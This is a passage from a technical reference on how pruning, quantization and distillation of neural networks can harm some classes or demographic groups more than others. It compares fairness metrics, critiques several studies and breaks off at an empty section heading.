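Men have the lower error rate because only about 2.3% of them are blond, compared with about 20% of women, and the network labels nearly all non-blond men correctly.

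A wrong hair colour harms nobody, but suppose the label led to something people wanted. The group that counts as worse off, and whether pruning increased the inequality, would depend on the metric:

| Metric | Gap, original | Gap, pruned | Who is worse off | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | 4.8 points | 6.0 points | Women | Wider |
| Demographic parity | 17.9 points | 16.2 points | Men | Narrower |
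| Equal opportunity | 43.6 points | 41.1 points | Blond men | Narrower |
| Equalized odds: false positive rate | 3.2 points | 3.0 points | Non-blond women | Narrower |
| Predictive parity | 34 points | 45 points | Men labelled blond | Wider |

Both equalized-odds gaps narrowed even though recall fell and false positives rose for both sexes. The recall gap narrowed because recall fell by 7.7 points for women and 5.3 for men. An engineer who looked only at these gaps would conclude that pruning had made the classifier slightly fairer.

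Even that conclusion depends on subtracting one recall from the other. The ratio of women's recall to men's rose from 2.17 before pruning to 2.28 afterwards. The Gini index, a measure of income inequality that Sheng and colleagues compare with the max-min gap, also depends on proportions, and it rose from 0.184 to 0.195 for the two recalls.

Hooker and colleagues emphasise relative changes. Men's false positive rate rose by 49.5% and women's by 6.3%, and they conclude that compression sacrifices performance on rare attributes to preserve the overall result. But men's rate rose from 0.93% to 1.39%, less than half a percentage point. The rise also came almost entirely from older men, whose rate doubled from 1.12% to 2.25%, while young men's went from 0.81% to 0.86%. The recall results fit the conclusion less well, because blond women lost more percentage points of recall than blond men despite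 being far more common in the data.

In absolute numbers, most of the errors added by pruning fall on blond women. The published rates imply that the test set of about 20,000 images contains only about 180 blond men, compared with about 2,500 blond women. By this reference's calculation, an average pruned network wrongly labels about 190 more blond women than an original network does, 10 more blond men, 35 more non-blond men and 26 more non-blond women. The figure for blond men is the least certain, since 180 images are too few to test a single network for a five-point loss.

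### Census records and the opposite pattern

In the CelebA study, gaps narrowed while everyone's results worsened. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (September 2026), gaps between racial groups widened even though recall rose for every group. The study distilled a model with 53 million parameters into one with 8,546 and tested both on the UCI Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The study treats a positive prediction as a loan approval.

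| Gap | Original | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, by sex | 18.0 points | 17.6 points |
| Equalized odds, by sex | 9.3 points | 8.0 points |
| Demographic parity, by race | 24.0 points | 25.6 points |
| Equalized odds, by race | 43.1 points | 49.0 points |

The distilled model looks slightly fairer by sex and less fair by race. The gap by race grew because recall rose more for some groups than for others. Recall for Black applicants, for example, rose from 47.4% to 63.2%. An engineer who rejected the distilled model because of the gap by race would return to a model that approved fewer of the qualified applicants in every group.

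The evidence for either reading is weak. The test set had 2,000 records, and the audit included any racial group with at least 20 of them. About 24% of people in the dataset are high earners, so a group of 20 would include about five, and one more correct answer would raise its recall by 20 points. The equalized-odds gap increased by only 5.9 points. The two recalls for Black applicants match 9 and then 12 correct answers out of 19. If those were the counts, the improvement comes from three people. The experiment also used only one training seed.

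The study's fairness audit is also not quite consistent with its main results, which put the distilled model's overall recall at 59.5%, below the original's 61.2%. Overall recall should not fall if every sizeable group's recall rises. The audit probably used a different training run.

### Levelling down

A gap in recall can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for cases where a method makes the better-off group worse off and that loss helps no one else.

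Their example is an AI system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. The developers first relabel some borderline Black patients from low risk to high risk, which finds more of their cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point, further relabelling would cause too many false alarms, and a gap in recall remains. The developers can still close it by relabelling borderline white patients from high risk to low risk. Suppose recall has reached 78% for Black patients and is 85% for white patients. For every 1,000 white patients with cancer, closing the gap this way would miss 70 more cases, and it would find no more cancers in Black patients.

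Enforcing equal recall can make a group worse off even if no one intends it. Equal recall can mean 90% for both groups or 10% for both, so developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the metric. Changing a predicted label reduces accuracy least where the model is unsure, and both groups contain unsure cases. The way to equalise recall with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to raise it for the worse-off group and lower it for the better-off group. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard example code of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on the UCI Adult data, the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost under all three metrics they tried. They also cite an analysis of computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, which found that most fairness methods improved equal opportunity by lowering average recall for every group.

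Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down harms people needlessly where performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine, and shows a lack of equal concern for those affected. They add that it conflicts with most theories of just distribution. Making a better-served group worse off neither benefits the worst off, as prioritarians want, nor helps everyone have enough, as sufficientarians want.

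One reply is that equality is valuable in itself. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that levelling down can be better in one respect even when it is worse overall, but this gives a hospital no reason to miss 70 cancers.

Hardt and colleagues make the more practical argument that if a model must perform equally well for every group, poor performance on a minority costs the company using it money, which gives the company a reason to collect better data. How well this works depends on whom the errors harm. A lender that has to turn away good customers loses money, but a missed cancer mainly harms the patient. The argument is stronger for compression than for most uses of machine learning, because the engineer can easily improve the worse-off group's results by compressing less.

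A third reply is that some losses help others. If a clinic can scan only 500 people, giving fewer scans to one group leaves more for another. Mittelstadt and colleagues exclude such cases, objecting only to losses that help no one else.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that gaps are useful as warnings, but they are concerned about using them to choose a model. In the CelebA results, an engineer who chose the candidate with the smallest equalized-odds gaps would prefer the networks at 95% sparsity to the originals, even though the sparse networks are worse for blond and non-blond people of both sexes. To avoid this, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates, such as a minimum recall, that every group must reach.

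### What precision leaves out

Some recent work on fair compression reports each group's precision but not its recall. *FairLRF* (Guo, Xia and Shi, 2025) compresses networks by low-rank factorization, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of smaller ones. It tests the method on Fitzpatrick-17k, a dataset of photographs of 114 skin conditions, and reports precision for each skin-tone group, averaged over the conditions, but gives recall only as a gap between the groups.

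| Measure | Original | FairLRF |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision over conditions, light skin | 50.3% | 59.9% |
| Average precision over conditions, dark skin | 57.1% | 53.9% |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.281 | 0.210 |

The recall gap shrank by a quarter, but the table doesn't show whether the model now finds more conditions in the worse-served group or fewer in the better-served one. The second is plausible because the method aims to remove weights whose loss harms the worse-served group as little as possible and the better-served group as much as possible, which is levelling down by design. Precision fell by about three points for dark skin, the better-served group, and rose by almost ten points for light skin. The method therefore did more than level down, but recall for light skin may not have risen, since precision can rise while recall falls.

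*FairCompressAgent* (Guo and Shi, 2026) has a language model use the same measures to choose among 40 ways of compressing a skin-disease classifier. In one test, a compressed model is acceptable if average precision falls by at most one point and the equal-opportunity gap does not grow. The chosen model met both conditions and needed 59.5% less storage.

But a model could pass this test even if it stopped detecting one disease entirely. Guo and Shi set precision to zero for any condition that the model never predicts in a group. With 114 conditions, one such zero lowers the average by at most 0.9 points, by this report's calculation, which is within the limit. If the model misses every case of the disease in both groups, recall is zero in both, so the gap for that disease disappears and the equal-opportunity measure would improve.

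Both papers also give a formula for equalized odds that adds the difference in recall to the difference in false positive rate before taking the absolute value. If one group's recall is ten points higher and its false positive rate ten points lower, the differences cancel and the score is zero, which means perfect fairness, even though that group is better off on both measures. Taking the absolute value of each difference first, or reporting the two gaps separately, avoids this problem.

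### Choosing by the cost of each error

The choice of metric should start from what happens to people when the model is wrong. Hardt and colleagues include a loss function that assigns a cost to each combination of true and predicted label. If correct answers cost nothing, the average cost per member of a group is

cost = (cost of a miss) × p × (1 − recall) + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − p) × (false positive rate)

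In the CelebA study, pruning added about 1.2 misses and 4.5 false alarms per 1,000 men, and 15.6 misses and 2.2 false alarms per 1,000 women. These figures are this reference's own calculations. If both errors are equally harmful, pruning did about three times as much harm per woman as per man. Pruning harmed men more only if a false alarm is more than about six times as harmful as a miss.

The average harm per person is useful for comparing total harm, but like overall accuracy, it would barely change if a classifier failed on everyone in a group as rare as blond men. It is therefore better to use the harm of each error to decide which one matters most, then compare that error's rate among the people it could happen to.

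| Situation | Error that matters most | Rate to compare across groups |
|---|---|---|
| A positive label leads to treatment or a benefit | Missing someone who qualifies | Recall (equal opportunity) |
| A positive label leads to a penalty or an accusation | Flagging someone wrongly | False positive rate |
| Both errors do serious harm | Both | Recall and false positive rate (equalized odds) |
| Someone acts on positive labels and cannot check them | A label that means less for one group | Precision (predictive parity) |
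| The recorded labels are themselves biased | Repeating the bias | Share labelled positive (demographic parity) |
| Both errors cost the same and base rates are similar | Any error | Accuracy |

Recall is the better choice for most disease classifiers. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) also recommends it when false negatives are the greater worry, and adds that equal opportunity is still easy to satisfy. The engineer should nevertheless monitor the false positive rate.

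It matters who bears each cost. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a future offender costs between 2.6 and 15 times as much as wrongly labelling someone high risk, which would favour comparing recall. But those estimates concern the cost to society, while the defendant bears the cost of a wrong high-risk label. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which high-risk defendants get the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then

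difference = (longest sentence − shortest sentence) × (difference in false positive rates)

If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence and the two groups' false positive rates differ by 15 percentage points, people who would not reoffend spend an average of 1.8 months longer in prison in one group than in the other. If the same score were used instead to give job training to people labeled high-risk, the label would be a benefit, and recall would be the rate to compare.

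Demographic parity is the only one of the five metrics that does not use the true labels, which is an advantage when those labels are unreliable. COMPAS researchers could record only the reoffending that the authorities detected, and Chouldechova notes that US police clear fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the difference distorts every metric based on recorded reoffending. The engineer must weigh that distortion against the risk that a model satisfies demographic parity while selecting the wrong people.

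The engineer should choose the metric, classes and measures before seeing the test results. The report should state the metric and the reason for choosing it, and give the four cells of the confusion matrix for each group before and after compression. Readers who weigh the errors differently can then compute the metric they prefer.

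## Knowing when compression is likely to harm some classes more

Few teams can test every class and group with enough images and training runs, so it helps to know beforehand when compression tends to harm some classes or groups more than others. Researchers have studied five possible predictors: the amount of the network removed, the number of training examples in a class, the difficulty of the task, the size of the original network, and the compression method. Most agree that heavy pruning of small networks hurts weak classes most. They disagree about how much pruning a larger network can take before this happens.

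### How much of the network the engineer removes

Good and colleagues tested different degrees of pruning on image datasets with classes of about the same size, so class size could not explain the results. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 30 networks and pruned each to five sparsity levels, from 50% to 98%. After light pruning, the slope α was usually below 1, meaning that classes moved relatively closer to the average. After heavy pruning, it was above 1.

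Their appendix also gives the variance of the class recalls. The table shows the square root of that variance, calculated for this reference. It is roughly the typical distance, in percentage points, between a class's recall and the average. The dataset is CIFAR-10, and the networks are ResNets, a common family of image classifiers named by their number of layers.

| Network | Original | 50% sparsity | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
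|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-32 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-44 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-56 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-110 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 11.6 |

Removing half the weights narrowed the spread by less than half a point, if at all, but removing 98% nearly doubled it in the deepest network and tripled it in the shallowest.

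The slight narrowing may have little to do with removing weights. The pruned networks were fine-tuned after pruning, so they trained for longer than the originals, and Good and colleagues gave no unpruned network the same extra training. They also tried CHIP, which removes whole channels, the units of an image network. At about 43% sparsity, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 93.4% and the slope fell to 0.52. That gain of almost five points probably comes from better training rather than a smaller network.

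*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) included a control for fine-tuning in its experiments on DeiT-III, a transformer network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuning the network without pruning lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 81.6%. Pruning it to 90% sparsity and then fine-tuning it the same way lowered accuracy to 61.5%. Comparing the pruned network only with the original would overstate the loss from pruning, because about two of the 22 points lost come from fine-tuning. Zhang also pruned the network to 70% sparsity without retraining, and recall on the class "American alligator" fell from 92% to 48%. With retraining, overall accuracy at that sparsity stayed within a few points of the original.

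A fall in overall accuracy is a useful warning that compression may be harming some classes more than others, but steady accuracy is weaker evidence that every class is safe. Good and colleagues tested two recent methods, CHIP and lottery-ticket pruning, on ResNet-56. With both, the slope exceeded 1 only at compression levels where accuracy had fallen below the original model's. Lottery-ticket pruning repeatedly removes a fifth of the remaining weights, resets the others to their starting values and trains again. At 91% sparsity, its slope was still about 1 and accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 85.5% originally. At 96.5% sparsity, the slope was 1.24 and accuracy was 81.1%.

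These results come from statistical tests, not proofs. Good and colleagues proved only that recall balances sum to zero when classes are equally large, which is true of every classifier, pruned or not. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, overstates this by crediting them with proving that pruning inherently distorts recall even on balanced data. Random pruning was an exception in Good and colleagues' experiments. It never produced a slope above 1, although it scattered the class recalls far more widely than magnitude pruning did.

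The compression level at which damage begins also varies between systems. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites work by Hutiri and colleagues on keyword spotting, where a small device listens for a few spoken commands. They found that removing more than half of the weights can sharply widen the gap between female and male speakers. The ResNets above showed no extra spread at that level.

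### Rare and visually complex classes

Paganini ran the largest study of class size, with 120,906 pruned networks and 949,298 class results. The networks had four designs, and seven pruning methods removed weights from them over 20 rounds. Paganini fitted a linear regression to separate the effects of the many settings. It predicts each class's recall after pruning from variables that include sparsity, the class's size, visual complexity and recall in the original network, as well as the dataset, the network and the methods of pruning and retraining.

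Class size here means the class's share of the training images minus the average share. Visual complexity is the average entropy of the class's images:

entropy = −Σ pᵥ × log₂ pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of pixels with value v. A blank image has an entropy of zero, and an image that uses 256 brightness levels equally has an entropy of 8 bits.

The fitted weight is 1.24 for class size and −0.024 for entropy. If two classes have the same original recall and differ only in that one's training share is one percentage point lower, the regression predicts that its recall after pruning will be about 1.2 points lower. Each extra bit of entropy lowers the predicted recall by about 2.4 points. The regression accounts for three quarters of the variation in recall (adjusted R² of 0.753), but that figure includes the contributions of sparsity, network design and original recall, so it does not measure how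 well size and complexity alone predict harm.

A linear fit is also a poor match for recall because it can predict impossible values, below zero or above 100%. Paganini acknowledges this, suggests a model suited to bounded outcomes, and notes that the fit's assumptions fail near the limits. Classes that a pruned network has almost stopped recognising have recall near zero, so the regression is least reliable for the classes a fairness check most needs to find.

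The straight line also weights a percentage point of class size equally in every dataset. EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, has 62 classes with an average share of 1.6%. By this reference's calculation, even a class with almost no training images would lose only about two points of predicted recall for being rare. In a dataset with ten classes, a class with half the average share would lose about six points.

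The number of results makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many of the results are not independent. Each network contributes results from up to 20 rounds of pruning, and classes in the same network compete for labels. The regression's Durbin–Watson statistic is 0.914, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between neighbouring errors. The statistic would be about 2 if those errors were unrelated. Paganini used standard errors that allow for correlation only between rows of data up to three apart.

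More seriously, size and complexity are properties of a class, and the datasets have just over 200 classes between them, however many networks are trained. The regression's t-statistic for class size is 53.5, when about 2 is usually enough for significance. If the errors for each class had a correlation of only 0.05 across all its results, the statistic would fall to about 4, by this reference's rough calculation. The effect could still be real, but it would have only ordinary statistical support.

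The regression also doesn't test whether rare classes fall further behind as pruning gets heavier. It fits one penalty for being rare and applies it equally at 20% and 99% sparsity. Paganini concludes that the disparity grows with sparsity, and the plotted recall curves for several datasets spread apart. But testing this in the regression would require an interaction term between class size and sparsity.

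Holste and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they followed the same diseases through increasing levels of pruning, and found earlier and larger losses on the rare ones. Their two chest X-ray datasets contain 112,120 and 257,018 images, and the number of training images per disease ranges from under 100 to over 70,000. Some rare diseases may also be harder to see on an X-ray, so rarity may not fully explain the losses.

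For quantization, *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same pattern. The software uses statistics of the whole dataset, which common classes dominate, to choose which values it can store. Rare classes may then have to share a few closely spaced values, especially at four or two bits. The paper notes that few studies have examined how low-bit quantization affects rare classes, so the risk is plausible but has little direct evidence.

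### Harder tasks and smaller networks

Good and colleagues found that pruning intensified inequality more on harder datasets. Slopes were higher for CIFAR-10's colour photographs than for MNIST's handwritten digits at every level up to 95% sparsity, but higher than for Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing only at 90% and 95%. However, they used ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 and LeNet for the two easier datasets, so the difference could come from the network. They also compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using ResNet-56 for both, and found clearly higher slopes for CIFAR-100 at 95% and 98% sparsity. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many images per class, so the higher slopes may not come from the number of classes alone.

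Network size gave clearer results. At 95% and 98% sparsity, each smaller ResNet had a higher slope than the next larger one, up to 56 layers. ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 did not differ clearly under magnitude pruning. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which lists "greater model complexity" among the factors that intensify inequality.

Biswas shows that the number of remaining weights is a poor guide to the harm from compression when networks have different designs. The fact that a smaller network has fewer weights left at the same sparsity may therefore not explain the harm. The study covers detectors that sort internet traffic into one harmless type and 33 types of attack. It counts a type as damaged if, in at least three of five networks, its recall falls by at least ten points and by more than twice the normal variation between seeds.

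| Detector and pruning | Weights left | Types damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 80% of every layer | 5,823 | 17 |
| Convolutional network, 80% overall with one threshold | 5,824 | 0 |
| Perceptron, 90% | 5,145 | 0 |
| Perceptron, 95% | 3,007 | 0 |
| Transformer, 97% | 7,305 | 7 |
| Transformer, 98.5% | 3,987 | 8 |

The percentages for the transformer and the perceptron, a simple fully connected network, exclude a few layers that Biswas held at 80%. The perceptron had no damaged types, even though it kept about half as many weights as the first convolutional network. Within one design, heavier pruning still did more harm. The transformer had one damaged type at 80% sparsity, three at 90% and four at 95%.

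Model size seems to matter for quantization too. Ginjala and colleagues compressed several sizes of Whisper, a speech recogniser, and found that the unequal harm from storing weights in fewer than eight bits diminished as model size increased. Results for language models are less consistent. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) reports tests of 18 compression methods and settings on BERT, a language model often used as a text classifier. Subgroups were defined by both true label and a second attribute. Performance on the worst-performing subgroup depended on the compression method as well as model size, and compression did not always make it worse.

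### Sparse face classifiers that stayed accurate

In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) challenge the view that heavy pruning must increase bias. They trained ResNet-18 to predict all 40 yes-or-no attributes at once in CelebA, the celebrity photo dataset on which Hooker and colleagues had found uneven damage. Average accuracy was 90.4% for the unpruned networks, 91.0% at 90% sparsity, 91.5% at both 98% and 99%, and 91.1% at 99.5%. Each figure is an average over five seeds.

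Their main measure of bias is bias amplification, which compares the people to whom a network gives a label with the people to whom it truly applies. For an attribute that is more common among women, such as blond hair, it is

bias amplification = women's share of those labelled blond − women's share of those truly blond

A positive value means that the network exaggerates the link between sex and hair colour. Across attributes, amplification rose only slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity and more clearly beyond that. Iofinova and colleagues found similar results with a larger ResNet. With MobileNet, a compact network for phones, the same trends appeared at slightly lower sparsities, which fits the finding that smaller networks are more vulnerable.

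The pruning rule may explain part of the disagreement with earlier work. Hooker and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer, while Iofinova and colleagues removed the smallest weights across the whole network. In the attack detectors at 80% sparsity, the per-layer rule damaged 17 types of traffic, while a single threshold for the whole network damaged none. When Biswas pruned gradually, the per-layer rule damaged eight types and the global rule damaged none.

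But the detector was unusually fragile because its first layer has only 192 weights, and the per-layer rule left it with 38. Biswas points out that the earlier image networks had much larger first layers and that the standard software for pruning them does not prune the first layer. The same collapse therefore probably did not happen on CelebA. Global pruning does not guarantee equal treatment either, since Holste and colleagues used it and still found larger losses on rare diseases.

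Language models provide weaker evidence that it matters which layers lose weights. In *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide*, Zhang (2026) pruned three language models to 60% sparsity. Removing fewer weights from the early layers reduced the worst group's increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 12.6% to 20.9%. The groups were kinds of text, such as rare programming code, not groups of people.

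Longer training is another likely reason. Iofinova and colleagues trained their 40-attribute networks for 100 passes through the data and say that long training raised accuracy and lowered their bias measures. They credit the pruning rule and the training schedule together for their better accuracy, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

When Iofinova and colleagues trained networks on a single attribute, as Hooker and colleagues had done, sparsity had very little effect on bias amplification by sex, so training on all 40 attributes at once does not explain why pruning looked harmless. The single-attribute networks were more biased before pruning. Amplification in the unpruned network was 0.15 with single training and 0.04 with joint training for "oval face", and 0.11 and 0.03 for "big nose". Joint training therefore lowers bias in unpruned and moderately pruned networks, but this advantage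 shrinks at very high sparsity.

The choice of measure matters because bias amplification can fall even as recall gets worse. By this reference's calculation from the error rates that Hooker and colleagues published, women make up about 93.2% of the truly blond people in the test set, 94.6% of those the original networks label blond, and 93.2% of those the networks at 95% sparsity label blond. Bias amplification therefore fell from about 1.4 points to almost zero, even though recall fell and false positives rose for both sexes. The pruned networks missed more blond women and wrongly labeled more men blond, and these two changes happened to bring the share of women among people labeled blond closer to the true share.

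Another measure in the same study is closer to recall. For each attribute, Iofinova and colleagues divide the number of times the network predicts the less common answer by the number of times that answer is true. The average ratio fell from 0.90 in the original networks to 0.81 at 99.5% sparsity. A network cannot correctly identify more cases than it predicts, so average recall on the less common answers was at most 90% before pruning and at most 81% afterwards. Recall did not necessarily fall, because the remaining predictions could have been correct more often. But accuracy rose over the same range, so it would not have revealed a drop in recall.

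The pruning rule and the length of training are therefore the most likely reasons why accuracy rose in one study and fell in the other. The disagreement about bias is harder to settle, because changing the bias measure could by itself reverse the conclusion about the earlier networks. Publishing per-class recall by sex for the later networks would show how much of the disagreement is real.

### Pruning, quantization and distillation compared

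Quantization usually looks safer than pruning in direct comparisons, but these rarely compare the methods at equal accuracy or size. In the 2019 ImageNet study, for example, 8-bit quantization changed fewer classes than heavy pruning but more than light pruning that gave the same accuracy. Biswas found no change in the attack detector's scores after storing its weights as 16-bit numbers or converting its linear layer to 8-bit integers. Both are mild compared with removing 80% of the weights, and pruning with a global threshold did not damage any type of traffic either.

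The comparison by Ginjala and colleagues is more useful because both methods could shrink the largest Whisper model enough for a phone. One was Wanda, a pruning method that ranks each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. Removing half the weights this way more than doubled the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers. The other method, storing the weights in four bits, saves more memory but had smaller effects, mostly on particular groups. Distillation narrowed the gaps between accents, with one exception among the ethnic groups. These results come from speech recognition, not classification, so they are only a guide to what a classifier might do.

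For language models, Kolluri and colleagues cite two direct comparisons from 2024 that found pruning riskier than quantization. Xu and colleagues compared effects on protected groups, and Hong and colleagues trustworthiness more broadly. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how likely quantized models are to answer "yes" for different groups of people. Quantization shifted these probabilities similarly for every group and barely changed which group the models favoured, but differences between groups grew in longer generated text. A language model used as a yes-or-no classifier may therefore be less affected than one that writes its answer out. Even so, similar average shifts can flip more decisions in a group with many borderline cases.

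The harm to a group can depend on how bits are distributed across a model as well as on how many are used. In *FairQuant*, Woergaard and Selvan (2026) gave different parts of medical image classifiers different numbers of bits, depending partly on how much each part mattered to each group of patients. With an average of about four to six bits, the worst-served group did better than with a uniform four or even eight bits, and accuracy was close to that of the 8-bit version.

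The data used to guide compression also matter. Some quantization methods need sample inputs, and *Compressed Models Decompress Race Biases* (2023) found that using synthetic faces instead of real ones reduced racial bias in a quantized face recogniser. In Zhang's experiments on pruned language models, using a sample balanced across groups, instead of ordinary web text, to choose which weights to remove reduced the worst group's increase in perplexity by 21.7% with Wanda and 31.5% with another method, SparseGPT.

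The retraining method can greatly change how many people are at risk of a new error from a pruned classifier, even when sparsity is the same and accuracy is almost the same. Joseph and colleagues pruned an ImageNet network to 47% sparsity and retrained it in different ways. With a standard method, accuracy was 76.35%, and the pruned network misclassified 1,185 test images that the original had classified correctly. When they trained it to match the original's raw scores, accuracy was 76.13%, but there were only 500 such images.

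Distillation raises recall for some classes and lowers it for others. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) compares teachers with their students on five image datasets with classes of roughly equal size. Depending on the dataset and settings, 10% to 41% of classes had significantly different recall in the student than in the teacher. When the student was instead compared with the same kind of model trained without a teacher, 10% to 32% of classes differed. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual significance threshold. The reported shares include classes that improved, so fewer were harmed.

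The temperature of distillation helps to determine which pattern the student ends up with. Before turning the scores zᵢ into probabilities, the engineer divides them by a number T:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, while a temperature of 4 gives 42%, 33% and 25%. A higher temperature thus gives more weight to the teacher's ranking of the less likely classes. In the experiments in *What is Left After Distillation?*, students trained at high temperatures kept the teacher's pattern of strong and weak classes, and were sometimes fairer than the teacher. Students trained at low temperatures were more like those trained without a teacher.

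Distillation can pass a teacher's faults on to its student. In an experiment on classifying gender from faces, *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) starts with a student that is about equally accurate on three racial groups and a teacher that is more accurate overall but weaker on one of them. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy, but the teacher's weaker group gained less than the others. No group lost accuracy on average, so the harm was a new accuracy gap between groups. A team whose original model has a known weak group should therefore compare the student with both the teacher and a network of the same size trained without a teacher.

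### Conditions to watch for

The ratings below reflect how many networks and systems the researchers tested and how well they separated each condition from others.

| Condition | Usual effect on weaker classes or groups | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning to 95% sparsity or more | Larger relative losses | Strong for small image networks; mixed for CelebA, where the measure and training matter |
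| Pruning to 50–75% sparsity | Little change, or a slight narrowing of gaps | Moderate; Good and colleagues had no control for extra training, and some speech systems fare worse |
| Few training images in a class | Larger losses | Moderate; Paganini and Holste and colleagues agree, but rare classes may also be harder |
| High visual complexity | Lower recall after pruning | Weak; one regression with a crude measure of complexity |
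| Harder task | Larger relative losses under heavy pruning | Moderate; tasks also differed in network or in images per class |
| Smaller network of the same design | Larger relative losses under heavy pruning | Strong on CIFAR-10, limited elsewhere |
| Same share removed from every layer, including a tiny first layer | Severe losses in many classes | Strong for the detector that Biswas tested; unknown for most others |
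| 8-bit quantization | Usually small | Moderate; few comparisons at equal accuracy |
| Quantization to four bits or fewer | Varies, with more harm in small models | Weak for classifiers; better for speech recognition |
| Distillation from a teacher with a weak group | The student may copy the weakness | Moderate that class patterns change; weak on which classes lose |

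## Finding the cause of a class's loss

A class can lose recall after compression for two reasons. It may be more sensitive than other classes, so that removing weights harms it however carefully the engineer does it. Or the cause may be the compression recipe. The recipe includes which layers lose weights, how the network is trained afterwards and which stored statistics it keeps. A bad choice can severely damage a network that still has plenty of weights.

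The remedy depends on the cause. If the class is sensitive to compression, the engineer has to compress the model less, give the class special treatment in training, or accept the loss. If the compression recipe is at fault, a better one can restore the class's recall at the same model size.

To tell whether the recipe or the class's sensitivity caused the loss, the engineer keeps the sparsity fixed and changes the recipe. If the loss disappears, the recipe caused it. If it persists under several sound recipes, the class is probably sensitive, and researchers call the loss intrinsic. Often each cause explains part of the loss.

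### A bound on the added training loss

*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the main theory of sensitivity. The theory concerns training loss, not recall. Training loss is the number that training is designed to reduce. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. The cross-entropy is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 0.69 when it is 50%.

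A group's added loss is its average training loss in the pruned network minus its average in the original. Tran and colleagues prove that

added loss ≤ G × d + ½ × λ × d² + a remainder of order d³

- d is the size of the weight change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pruning removes just two weights, of 0.3 and 0.4, d is 0.5.
- G is the length of the group's gradient, often called the gradient norm. The gradient lists how fast the group's loss rises as each weight increases. Its length is the steepest rise in any direction.
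- λ is the largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian, the table of second derivatives of its loss. It measures curvature, or how quickly the slope itself steepens in the direction where it steepens fastest.

The bound comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near the original weights with a slope term and a curvature term. The slope term adds at most G × d, when pruning moves the weights straight up the group's slope. The curvature term adds at most ½ × λ × d², when pruning moves them in the direction of greatest curvature.

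All groups share one network, so d is the same for each, and only G and λ can make their bounds differ. Here is a made-up example with d = 0.5, leaving out the remainder:

| Group | G | λ | Slope part | Curvature part | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Smaller | 0.9 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Removing more weights increases d, which raises both bounds and widens the gap between them.

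### Why small groups and uncertain examples raise the bound

Suppose the training data contain two groups, with shares p₁ and p₂, and training has reached an optimum. The slope of the overall loss is then zero in every direction. That overall slope is the weighted average of the two groups' gradients, g₁ and g₂, so

p₁ × g₁ + p₂ × g₂ = 0, and therefore g₂ = −(p₁ / p₂) × g₁

Training stops where the two groups' total gradients cancel out. If group 1 has 900 examples and group 2 has 100, group 2's average gradient is then nine times as long as group 1's.

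Tran and colleagues show that G, the length of a group's gradient, is at most the average, over the group's examples, of the prediction error times the sensitivity of the network's output to its weights. Groups that the original network recognises poorly therefore also tend to have longer gradients.

The curvature bound depends on how certain the network is. For a classifier with two classes, let f be the probability it gives to the positive class and y the true answer, 1 or 0. Then

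λ ≤ average of [f(1 − f) × s² + |f − y| × c]

Here s is how strongly an example's raw score responds to the weights, and c is the curvature of that score. (The paper writes both in terms of the probability, but the derivation works only for the raw score, before the network converts it to a probability.)

The factor f(1 − f) is largest at the decision boundary, where f is 0.5 and the factor is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 when f is 0.9 and to about 0.01 when f is 0.99. Other things being equal, an example on the boundary adds about 25 times as much to the first part of the curvature bound as one the network is 99% sure of. This fits the earlier observation that labels change first where the top two scores are close.

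### The evidence from face photographs

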